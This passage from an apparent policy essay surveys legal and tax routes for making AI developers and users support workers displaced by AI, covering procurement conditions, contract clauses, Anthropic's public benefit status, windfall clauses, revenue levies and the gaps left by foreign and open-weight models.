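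A government can attach conditions to a licence that a company needs in order to act. The railway unions relied on this when the Interstate Commerce Commission made protection for workers a condition of mergers. American developers generally do not need a licence to sell a model. They need local permits for data centres, but the Supreme Court requires conditions on land-use permits to be closely related, and roughly proportional, to the effects of the building. A county could probably charge a developer for a new road that its data centre makes necessary, but not for call-centre jobs lost in another state.

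Duties are easier to impose through procurement because the government is the customer. Since 1931, contractors on federal building projects have had to pay the wages prevailing in the area. Agencies could similarly require AI suppliers to pay 1 percent of each contract into a fund, or to help staff the agency no longer needs find other work. Developers could turn down the contracts, and the condition would not help the bank's staff, because the bank is a private customer.

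Developers could also write duties into their customer contracts. A clause might require customers to give workers 60 days' notice before replacing 50 or more of them with an agent. Developers already set rules on how customers may use their models, but enforcement is incomplete. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If only one developer imposed a notice clause, it might lose customers to rivals, as Spellbook's switch to OpenAI suggests. Dismissed workers could enforce the clause only if the contract gave them that right.

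A voluntary pledge has the weakest legal force, though Anthropic's corporate form adds a legal duty. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". Displaced call-centre staff seem to fit that description, but under Delaware law the directors owe them no enforceable duty. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance. At a listed company, they need shares worth $2 million or 2 percent of the total, whichever is less.

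A developer could make its pledge enforceable by signing a contract with an independent trust, like the one that took over the musicians' royalty. In 2020, researchers proposed a version of this called a windfall clause, under which a developer promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. In their example, the developer owed nothing until its annual profits passed 0.1 percent of world output, now more than $100 billion. Anthropic would have owed nothing for its third quarter, so a pledge meant for workers displaced now would have to be based on sales instead of profits.

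### Foreign developers and models anyone can download

Every route is harder when the developer is abroad. Anthropic accepts that the right policies for a country depend partly on where companies develop the models. Most of the leading sellers are in the United States, so much of the money that employers in Britain or the European Union save on wages may go abroad as payments to them.

Wossnig simulates both situations. In the model, taxes on company profits, robots, computing or tokens largely miss the income that a foreign AI owner takes out of the country. A levy on revenue from local customers does reach that income, as does a withholding tax, which the customer deducts from the payment before sending it abroad. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but both charges fall on payments by local customers, who are less likely to move than the developer's profits or computers.

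Britain already charges large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces 2 percent of the revenue they earn from British users, so a similar levy on AI sales would have a precedent. A withholding tax would be harder, because Britain's tax treaty with the United States generally prohibits one on royalties. Either tax could provoke the American government. In June 2025 Canada abandoned its tax on digital services after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

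Some critics cited by Wossnig think a tax on American providers would in effect subsidise foreign ones. The size of the advantage depends on who pays. If the law covers every company that sells to American customers, as a sales tax does, a foreign seller gains an advantage only if it avoids paying. If it covers only American developers, a 1 percent levy on software costing $50,000 a year gives foreign rivals a $500 price advantage. Few customers would switch for that, but a 10 percent levy would raise the advantage to $5,000.

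Open-weight models are the larger gap, and its size depends on where customers run them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and American hosting companies such as Fireworks already sell access to it. If the insurer bought access from one of them, the host would be an ordinary American seller and could pay the levy. A law that charged only the company that trained the model would not cover this sale.

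The insurer could avoid the levy by running the model on its own computers, but this is difficult with the most capable models because they are so large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Storing them at half a byte each takes 1.4 trillion bytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office server has. Many users would therefore rent computers, and a government could tax the rent, but that tax would also fall on people who rent the same machines for weather forecasting or film effects. Smaller models run on cheap equipment and may be good enough to settle routine insurance claims.

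Faivre and Cen point out that a charge on bought-in AI also encourages companies to build their own, but they think a low rate would lead few to do so from scratch. Companies can avoid starting from scratch by using a free model. Large technology companies already have their own models and could use them to replace their call centres without buying anything. A levy could also apply to such internal use, valued at market prices, but officials would have to find the use and estimate those prices.

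When an insurer runs a downloaded model on its own computers, their purchase may be the only transaction outsiders can see. Claims handlers it displaces would still have their rights against the insurer, such as notice and any severance it owes, and any publicly funded help. But about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali, so a government that taxed neither the model nor its use would have less money for that help as more employers replaced workers this way.
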